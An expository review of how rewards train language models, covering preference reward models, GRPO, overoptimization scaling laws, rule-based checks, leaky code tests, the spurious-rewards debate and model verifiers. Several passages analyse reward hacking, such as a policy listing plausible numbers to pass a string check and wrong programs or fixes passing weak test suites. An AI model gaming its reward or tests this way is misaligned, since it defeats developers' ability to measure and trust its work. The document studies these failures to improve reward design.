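# Rule-Based and Learned Rewards for Training Language Models: Coverage, Annotation Cost and Opacity

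## How a reward trains a language model, and how it is learned from preferences

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies the right name and then continues with text about state governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

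Post-training turns such a model into something people can use. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Only the reward separates good answers from bad at this stage, so its source matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as whether a maths answer equals a stored one. Many recipes use both. For instance, the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mixed verifiable rewards on reasoning problems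 with preference rewards for everything else.

### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The software draws a prompt from a stored collection, and the language model being trained, called the policy, samples one or more responses, called rollouts. Each rollout gets a reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from the initial model.

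Training a language model with a reward is a simpler form of ordinary reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out. A robot's actions change its surroundings, and it can receive a reward at every step. A language model's episode ends with its response, and the whole response usually gets one score, even if it is a two-page answer with one false sentence. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that such sparse rewards make it hard to credit the right part of a response.

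The whole aim fits in one formula:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Training adjusts the policy π to make the expression as large as possible. D is the set of prompts, x is one prompt, y is one response sampled from the policy, r(x, y) is the reward for that response, and 𝔼 is an average. The reference model π_ref is usually the policy before this stage of training.

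D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that reference. To estimate it, the software samples responses from the policy, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. A response that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to that average before division by the number of samples. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward.

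The formula is the same whether r comes from a ten-line script or a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

The optimizer also needs to know whether a given reward is high or low for its prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, trains an extra network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

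$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A_i is the advantage of rollout i, the signed weight with which training raises or lowers that rollout's probability. Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the rewards from that prompt contribute nothing to training.

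Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every rollout fails. If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65; if four succeed, each gets +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove this bias. However, this also reduces the weight on hard prompts that the policy has only just begun to solve, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

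### What computes the score, and what the score is about

The common division of rewards into "rule-based" and "learned" mixes two separate questions. The first is whether a fixed program or a trained model computes the score. The second is whether the score depends on the response's form (its layout, tags or length), its final answer, or the meaning of its content.

| Reward | What computes the score | What the score is about |
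|---|---|---|
| Format check | A program | Form |
| Answer match | A program | Final answer |
| Model verifier | A model | Final answer, compared by meaning with a stored reference answer |
| Preference reward model | A model | Meaning of the whole response, with its form mixed in |
| Rubric (a list of written criteria) | A model that grades each criterion | Whatever the criteria name: form, final answer or meaning |

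The corner where a program would score meaning is nearly empty, at least for ordinary prose.

The quality a reward model scores can vary independently of the training method. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes developers who train an ordinary preference reward model on pairs in which one response reaches the correct answer and the other does not. The architecture and loss stay the same, but the model scores correctness instead of what people like.

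Surveys of the field tend to classify rewards by mechanism. In *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) divides them into model-based and model-free. He describes model-based rewards as flexible and reusable across tasks, but reliant on costly preference data and at risk of exploitation. He considers model-free rewards simple and stable, but tied to one task. Pan and colleagues divide rewards into model-based, rule-based, and self-reward, where the policy grades itself, and call the three types complementary.

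Some of those trade-offs come from what the reward scores, rather than from whether a rule or a learned model does the scoring. For example, the complaint that rules ignore reasoning also applies to a neural verifier that looks only at the final answer, so replacing the rule with such a model would not fix the problem.

### From pairs of responses to a score

RLHF is meant for tasks where nobody can write a rule to check the output. Most people, for example, can pick the better of two summaries without being able to define "better". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that became standard, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.

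About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team trained a reward model on those pairs, then ran PPO against it on another 31,000 prompts, with a drift penalty like the one in the formula above.

The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer exchanged. In place of probabilities for the next token, the new layer outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. To learn from pairs, it needs a link between two such numbers and a human choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, provides it:

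$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the function σ converts the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is σ(1.0) = 0.73. If the labeller picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and the update widens the gap a little. If the labeller picked B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the scores towards each other with a gradient nearly three times as large.

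Over many labels these pushes balance. If 73 percent of labellers choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.0. The gap therefore measures how predictable people's choices are (it is the log odds, as Ouyang and colleagues note) and only indirectly how much better A is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a wider gap than an important one that splits opinion.

Adding 100 to both scores gives 101.2 and 100.2. The difference is still 1.0, so the probability and the loss don't change. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. The score therefore has no absolute meaning. A score of 1.2 does not mean a response is good, and the training loss does not justify treating a 3 on one prompt as better than a 2 on another.

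Ouyang and colleagues set the offset by convention, shifting all scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero. The offset hardly affects training, because GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean, and in the general objective it shifts the reward of every response to a prompt equally. It would matter to anyone who wanted to accept only responses that score above some threshold.

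### What one comparison leaves out

Researchers call preference feedback coarse because each comparison judges whole responses and records no reason for the choice. Suppose response A explains a drug's side effects clearly but gets the dose wrong, while response B gives the right dose in a muddled paragraph. A labeller who prefers A records only "A over B". Training then raises the score of everything in A, including the wrong dose.

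Labellers often mark how much better one response is than another, but according to Lambert, the common practice is to keep only which was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team added the margin of preference to the loss, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. A more thorough remedy is to collect finer labels. Wu cites Fine-Grained RLHF, in which separate segments of a response get their own feedback on relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

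A reward model can learn specific distinctions from many coarse labels. If answers with correct doses win more often than answers with wrong ones across thousands of medical pairs, the reward model can learn to favour correct doses, even though the dose is not marked in any single label. This works only if labellers notice the errors and correct doses are not correlated with something else labellers like, such as length or a confident tone.

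### InstructGPT and the discovery of a limit

The method worked, even if it was coarse. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models still hedged at length over simple questions and accepted false premises.

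The labels in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" were noisy. Two training labellers agreed on a pair about 73 percent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72 percent accuracy, and those of other labellers with just under 70 percent. The paper describes the procedure as aligning a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its contractors and researchers, and makes no claim about human values in general.

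A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, so if the policy trains against it for long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called it the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

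The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The left-hand curve describes reinforcement learning. The right-hand one describes best-of-n sampling, which samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without training the policy. The coefficients α and β (unrelated to the earlier penalty β) depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial gain per unit of drift, and β is the rate at which exploitation reduces that gain. The best stopping point, where the slope is zero, is d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had smaller β and so allowed more optimization before the curve turned down. Proxies of every size did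 little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues saw no sign that the KL penalty, though commonly used, improved the gold score at a given distance. It only made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues also warned that their result might depend on their training settings, so it is a weak reason to drop the penalty.

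Like the proxy, the gold model is a learned network, not a human judge. A fall in its score shows that the two reward models' scores have diverged, but not necessarily that people would like the answers less. The general pattern has held up well, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

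How far a policy can safely drift depends on how much preference data the reward was learned from. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for this relationship. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

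The attainable gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from about 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the attainable gain by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. A developer who allows more drift than log M supports is optimizing against noise.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 was built

If adding more preference pairs helps so little, the obvious next step is to improve their quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and concentrated on the labels, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public collections and training on the 26 million that passed their checks.

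The checking had two stages. In the first, human annotators verified a "gold" set under a strict protocol. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code executed, and they could consult language models but had to reach the verdict themselves. Language models then labelled a larger "silver" set, guided by similar gold examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs, tested it on the gold ones, found new pairs similar to those it got wrong, and sent these for labelling. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

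The second stage used no human annotators. The team trained another reward model, the "gold" model, on the human-verified pairs alone. From the remaining millions of pairs, they kept those whose original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks of reward models, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The comparisons within the project are more informative. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the small starting set. In a test on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by humans raised it by 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while those with the full protocol and tools added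 3.2. The team lacked the resources to repeat the whole pipeline with parts removed, so these figures describe one round of it.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy also doesn't show how well it withstands optimization. The closest evidence comes from best-of-n tests on five tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy kept rising with n for every model in the family except the 1.7-billion-parameter one, which did not improve on a set of graduate-level science questions. However, best-of-n optimizes against the reward much less strongly than a long reinforcement learning run does.

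### Errors and reward hacking

When a reward either accepts or rejects each response, its mistakes have standard names. Suppose the prompt asks how many minutes are in half a day, and a program rewards any response containing the string "720".

A *false positive* is a bad response that gets the reward, such as "Either 720 or 1,440", which passes this check. A *false negative* is a good response that does not get the reward, such as "seven hundred and twenty".

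*Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct responses that the program accepts. Suppose the policy produces 100 responses, and 50 are correct. If the program accepts 40 responses, and 36 of those are correct, precision is 36/40, or 90 percent, and recall is 36/50, or 72 percent. A preference reward model scores responses without accepting or rejecting them, so its errors are pairs of responses ranked in the wrong order.

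*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Under the "720" check, a policy that learns to list every plausible number will get the reward on nearly every prompt of this kind without improving its arithmetic. Aouad and colleagues use the term interchangeably with overoptimization, which they define more narrowly as the regime where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. The wider definition also covers the policy that lists numbers, because the reward no longer measures the quality of its answers, even if they get no worse.

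## Rewards computed by fixed rules: format, final answers and tests

The program that looks for "720" is a very small rule-based reward. Developers use more carefully written rules, most of which are of three kinds. A format check examines the layout of a response, an answer check compares its final answer with a stored one, and a test suite runs the code in the response.

These checks became a standard part of post-training within a few months. The Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, in November 2024. It introduced the term RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). On maths problems and instructions that a program can verify, Tülu 3 gave a fixed number of points to a response that passed the check and zero to any other. DeepSeek-V3, released the following month, used rules wherever a question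 allowed them and a reward model elsewhere, for example on creative writing. DeepSeek-R1 then made the approach popular in January 2025.

### How each check runs

A format check usually searches for a pattern. The policy is prompted to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, or its final answer inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. The program gives the reward if it finds the tags or the box. It doesn't check what is inside, so a box containing a wrong answer passes.

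An answer check has three steps. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the response ends with "$0.50$" in a box. The program first extracts the contents of the box. It then normalises them by removing dollar signs, spaces and units, which leaves "0.50". Finally, it compares the result with the reference. A string comparison wrongly rejects the answer because "0.50" and "1/2" contain different characters. A symbolic comparison parses both as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero, as it does here.

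Each step can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from Tülu 3 that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. These checkers usually err by rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected way, and they rarely accept a wrong one.

For code, the program extracts the policy's solution, compiles it if necessary and runs it in an isolated environment on prepared inputs. It compares each output with the expected one and typically gives the reward only if all match.

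Format rules, final-answer checks and tests don't evaluate the reasoning, so a policy that guesses the right number after nonsensical reasoning gets the same reward as one that derives it.

### The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known rule-based reward has only two terms. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning models, describes how the team trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 without any supervised fine-tuning. For each rollout, the reward was

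$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

with equal weight on both terms. The accuracy term came from an answer check for maths and from a compiler and test cases for competitive programming. The format term rewarded the policy for putting its reasoning inside the designated tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and the responses grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps, which neither term directly rewarded.

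The team gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. They had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model in response would take a lot of computing and complicate the pipeline.

The first reason fits what happened later in the project. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added reward models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts, but used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. Those models score a response without a reference answer, so this is weaker evidence against a model verifier, which has the correct answer to compare with.

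DeepSeek-R1 added a third rule-based reward, equal to the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. This slightly lowered performance, but the team kept the reward because people found the reasoning easier to read.

### What a format reward can teach

Under GRPO, the effect of the two-term reward depends on which rollouts happen to be in a group. Suppose each term is worth 1, and four rollouts cover every combination:

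| Answer | Layout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | As required | 2 | +1.41 |
| Correct | Missing tags | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | As required | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Missing tags | 0 | −1.41 |

The rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Training makes the first rollout more likely and the last less likely, and the rewards have no effect on the middle two. When format and correctness have equal weight, a correct answer without the tags earns the same reward as a wrong answer with them.

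Suppose the policy cannot solve a prompt. All four answers are wrong, but two have the tags, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. This group trains the policy only on layout, and as strongly as a group with two correct and two wrong answers would train it on correctness.

Giving the format term a smaller weight does not help with such groups. If format is worth 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantages to +1 and −1. The smaller weight helps in the table's mixed group, where the correct answer without tags would now get an advantage of +0.90 and the wrong answer with tags −0.90.

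A format reward can teach a layout that the policy already produces some of the time, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. Once every rollout has the right layout, the format term adds the same 1 to each reward. GRPO subtracts this constant with the mean, so only correctness affects the update.

This explains why several teams found that they could do without a format reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained language models to judge pairs of responses, with a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred response and −1 otherwise. Adding a format reward made no significant difference, because their distilled models already formatted their output properly. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, report that with a well-designed prompt, the models in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero, quickly learned the format from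 accuracy rewards alone.

An accuracy reward often rewards format too. If the program looks for the answer only in a box, a correct answer outside the box earns nothing, so the policy learns to use the box. A separate format term is most useful when the policy rarely puts a correct answer in the right place, or when developers want a layout that the answer check doesn't need, such as tagged reasoning.

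Learning a format can also raise test scores without improving the answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this with released models that other teams had trained by RLVR on maths. Lyu ran each model and its base version on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, then scored the same outputs in two ways. One used extractors copied from public code, several of which look for a boxed answer first. The other used a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text.

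On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, one model's measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only the box and 9.8 points with the more tolerant extractor. Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, switching to the more tolerant extractor reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82 percent of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. That share was 77 percent when language models, rather than Lyu's extractor, read the responses.

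The effect depends on the model and the test. It almost disappeared in a 32-billion-parameter pair whose base model already boxed its answers when asked, and it was close to zero on free-form maths, where both the base and the trained models nearly always used the box. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which extractors to apply to these benchmarks, so the 82 percent figure cannot be used directly to correct published results.

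### Tests that accept wrong programs

Code tests tend to accept incorrect programs, whereas maths checkers tend to reject correct answers written in a different form from the reference. A correct program can pass a test suite however it is written, but the suite runs it on only some inputs. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the policy's program starts from zero and replaces it whenever it finds something larger. The program is correct for any list containing a positive number, but it returns 0 for −5, −2 and −9. A suite that never tests a list of only negative numbers will reward it.

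Programmers call such suites leaky. The figures that Gupta and Joshi collected suggest that leaks are common:

- One team expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, about 80-fold. Measured success rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts each model had.
- On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the base-model programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these were really wrong, so the extended tests had errors of their own.
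- On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix a fault in a real software project, an attacker that could try repeatedly found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks. A single attempt succeeded on 18.4 percent.

The last figure comes from a deliberate search for holes, so it measures how often holes exist, not how often an ordinary policy ends up using one. In a training study on MBPP that the survey also covers, leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps, so the leaks gave some reward to bad programs without teaching the policy to write more of them.

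Repairing tests can take little work if developers know which test suites to fix. In the same study, sampling 16 programs per task before training predicted where the leaks would matter, and fixing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code. Having a language model write the new tests is riskier. In the software-project study, 61.9 percent of the repair tests that models wrote were defective and rejected the reference fix. Using such tests replaces false positives with false negatives.

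The proof checker Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so a missing test case cannot let a wrong proof pass. However, Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement it receives. If someone has translated the original problem into that statement incorrectly, a valid proof can earn the reward while solving a different or even trivial problem.

### The dispute over random rewards

The argument so far assumes that a model improves because the reward identifies good answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by making the reward progressively worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. Its accuracy before training was 49.4 percent.

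| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the response | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward is the hardest to explain. It rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the expected advantage of every response is zero. One might expect the policy to change randomly without improving.

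Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. The Qwen model also gained much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. On that test, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with a habit of the Qwen maths models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 percent of its responses, although it could not run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to over 90 percent. Without any training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. When the team gave the format reward only to responses without Python, the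 gain from that reward disappeared, so the model had apparently gained little from learning to box its answers.

The February 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that random rewards favour the habit because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the policy. When a response has a positive advantage, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds the old value by a set fraction, often 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.85 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.02. Random rewards push the probabilities of all tokens up and down, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so behaviour that was already common becomes more common.

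*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this effect is far too small to explain the gains. In its runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected only about one token in a thousand, and the ordinary training signal was calculated to be at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose with clipping switched off and could fall with it on. Shao and colleagues had seen no comparable gain without clipping in 650 steps, but their unclipped runs also varied with the random seed and sometimes improved by chance, so a handful of runs cannot settle the question.

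Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model. If n of G rollouts are correct, a true reward would give the correct ones a total of n(G − n)/G above the group mean. For 16 rollouts, that is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. With random rewards, this total averages zero. The loss is smaller for a strong model, so random rewards do it less damage and its accuracy fluctuates less. But because the whole signal is lost on average, the net push towards correct answers is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula therefore explains smoother training better than it explains improvement.

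Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Gupta and Joshi report that the Qwen model, given the first 60 percent of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500, against 3.8 percent for Llama. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

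Chen and colleagues dispute this too, because random rewards also improved a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in the run without clipping, before that run became unstable. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on that test, so the gain is poor evidence that contamination doesn't matter.

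Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting point. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, which wraps the question in conversation markers, substantially lowers the Qwen base models' accuracy. Training can recover that loss without teaching any mathematics. In an essay that discusses *Spurious Rewards* among other cases, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting of the base model achieves without any training.

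The newest evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and used them to train published checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's original training. Early checkpoints barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later ones improved, but only with correct rewards. Starting with checkpoints from mid-training, a stage with more curated and task-focused text, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs.

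One of their experiments separates the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it trains on. They took a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from shortly after the start of mid-training, and trained both on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. On responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On responses from the later checkpoint, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Both models trained on the same number of correct responses in each comparison, so Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain why the later model gained more.

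The paper's most striking results are the best of many runs. For example, the later checkpoint went from 13.5 to 80 percent in one run out of 16, but the average gain in that condition was 4.5 points. So random rewards can sometimes lead a suitably prepared model to a much better policy, but not reliably.

Memorised answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though they may still account for much of the gain on MATH-500. It is still unclear whether clipping contributes. The most consistent finding across the experiments is that the starting model matters. Random updates can strengthen useful behaviour the model already has, but they do little if it has none suitable. A large gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that a new reward works, unless random rewards improve the same model much less. Yet 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

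## Learned evaluators that check reasoning and answers

If the reference answer is "3 hours" and the policy answers "180 minutes", a string comparison rejects the answer. So does a symbolic comparison that strips the units, because 180 − 3 is not zero. A developer could add a rule for converting hours to minutes, but some equivalences depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same answer in a geometry problem about an angle but not in general.

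Under GRPO, such a mistake can make correct responses less likely. If three of four rollouts say "180 minutes" and one says "3 hours", the rule gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the update lowers the probability of the three "180 minutes" responses. If all four say "180 minutes", the prompt provides no training signal.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers. They trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard maths problems with such a checker and had language models regrade the rollouts. About a fifth of the rollouts were false negatives. At one early stage, 50 percent of the prompts had no correct rollout according to the rule, compared with 35 percent according to the language models. The most common cause was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation,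 such as an interval written as an inequality.

### How a model compares two answers

A model verifier replaces the final comparison in an answer check. It receives the reference answer and the policy's final answer, often with the question, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

A *discriminative* verifier outputs only a verdict. Examples are xVerify, a family of language models fine-tuned for this task, and TinyV, Xu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which outputs "True" or "False". A *generative* verifier writes out its reasoning first. For the journey above, it might write that an hour has 60 minutes and 3 × 60 is 180, so the answers match. The reasoning helps when the comparison needs some calculation. For instance, one reference answer in Huang and colleagues' data was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and the policy had correctly written n(n − 1)(n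 − 2)(n − 3)/24.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls its 7-billion-parameter model a generative verifier, but the model's instructions allow it to output only 0 or 1, which makes it discriminative by the definition above.

Their model can also give a soft score. Before a language model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Su and colleagues take the probabilities of the two verdicts and compute

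$$r=\frac{p(1)}{p(0)+p(1)}$$

If the verifier gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the reward is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. With a hard verdict, the reward would be 1.

Soft scores can separate rollouts that would all receive the same hard score. Four wrong answers that all earn 0 give the policy nothing to learn from, but soft scores of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 produce advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This is useful if the first answer really was closer to correct. Otherwise the policy learns from noise, which the division amplifies as much as it would a real difference in quality.

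These verifiers are designed for short final answers. When the reference is a paragraph, a small encoder, a network that converts text into numbers but cannot write text, can compare it with the response using less compute. PrefBERT, an encoder trained on quality ratings of long answers, takes a reference and a response and outputs one score. It can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference, which a count of overlapping words would miss. But a response can closely resemble the reference and still get an important number wrong, so a high score is weaker evidence of correctness than a match between two short answers.

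### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers first on stored answers and then during training. For the first test, they drew 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets and collected responses from several Qwen models, including some trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference answer, producing 8,000 labelled examples. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, a fifth of them from a general science dataset. Their agreement with GPT-4o, corrected for chance, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

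The team ran three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from the strongest of these models. Precision was about 99 percent or higher, so an answer that passed was almost certainly correct. Recall was lower, averaging 92 and 93 percent for the two checkers that can parse mathematical notation. The paper's headline average of 86 percent matches only the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings.

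Recall also fell as the models became stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult for the rules to compare. On the general science dataset, the three checkers recognised 35, 47 and 58 percent of the correct answers. A rule that works well early in training or on one subject may therefore reject many more correct answers later in training or on another subject.

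### Using a model only after the rule rejects

Answers that the rule accepts are nearly always correct, so a hybrid verifier accepts them without rechecking and sends only the rejected answers to a model.

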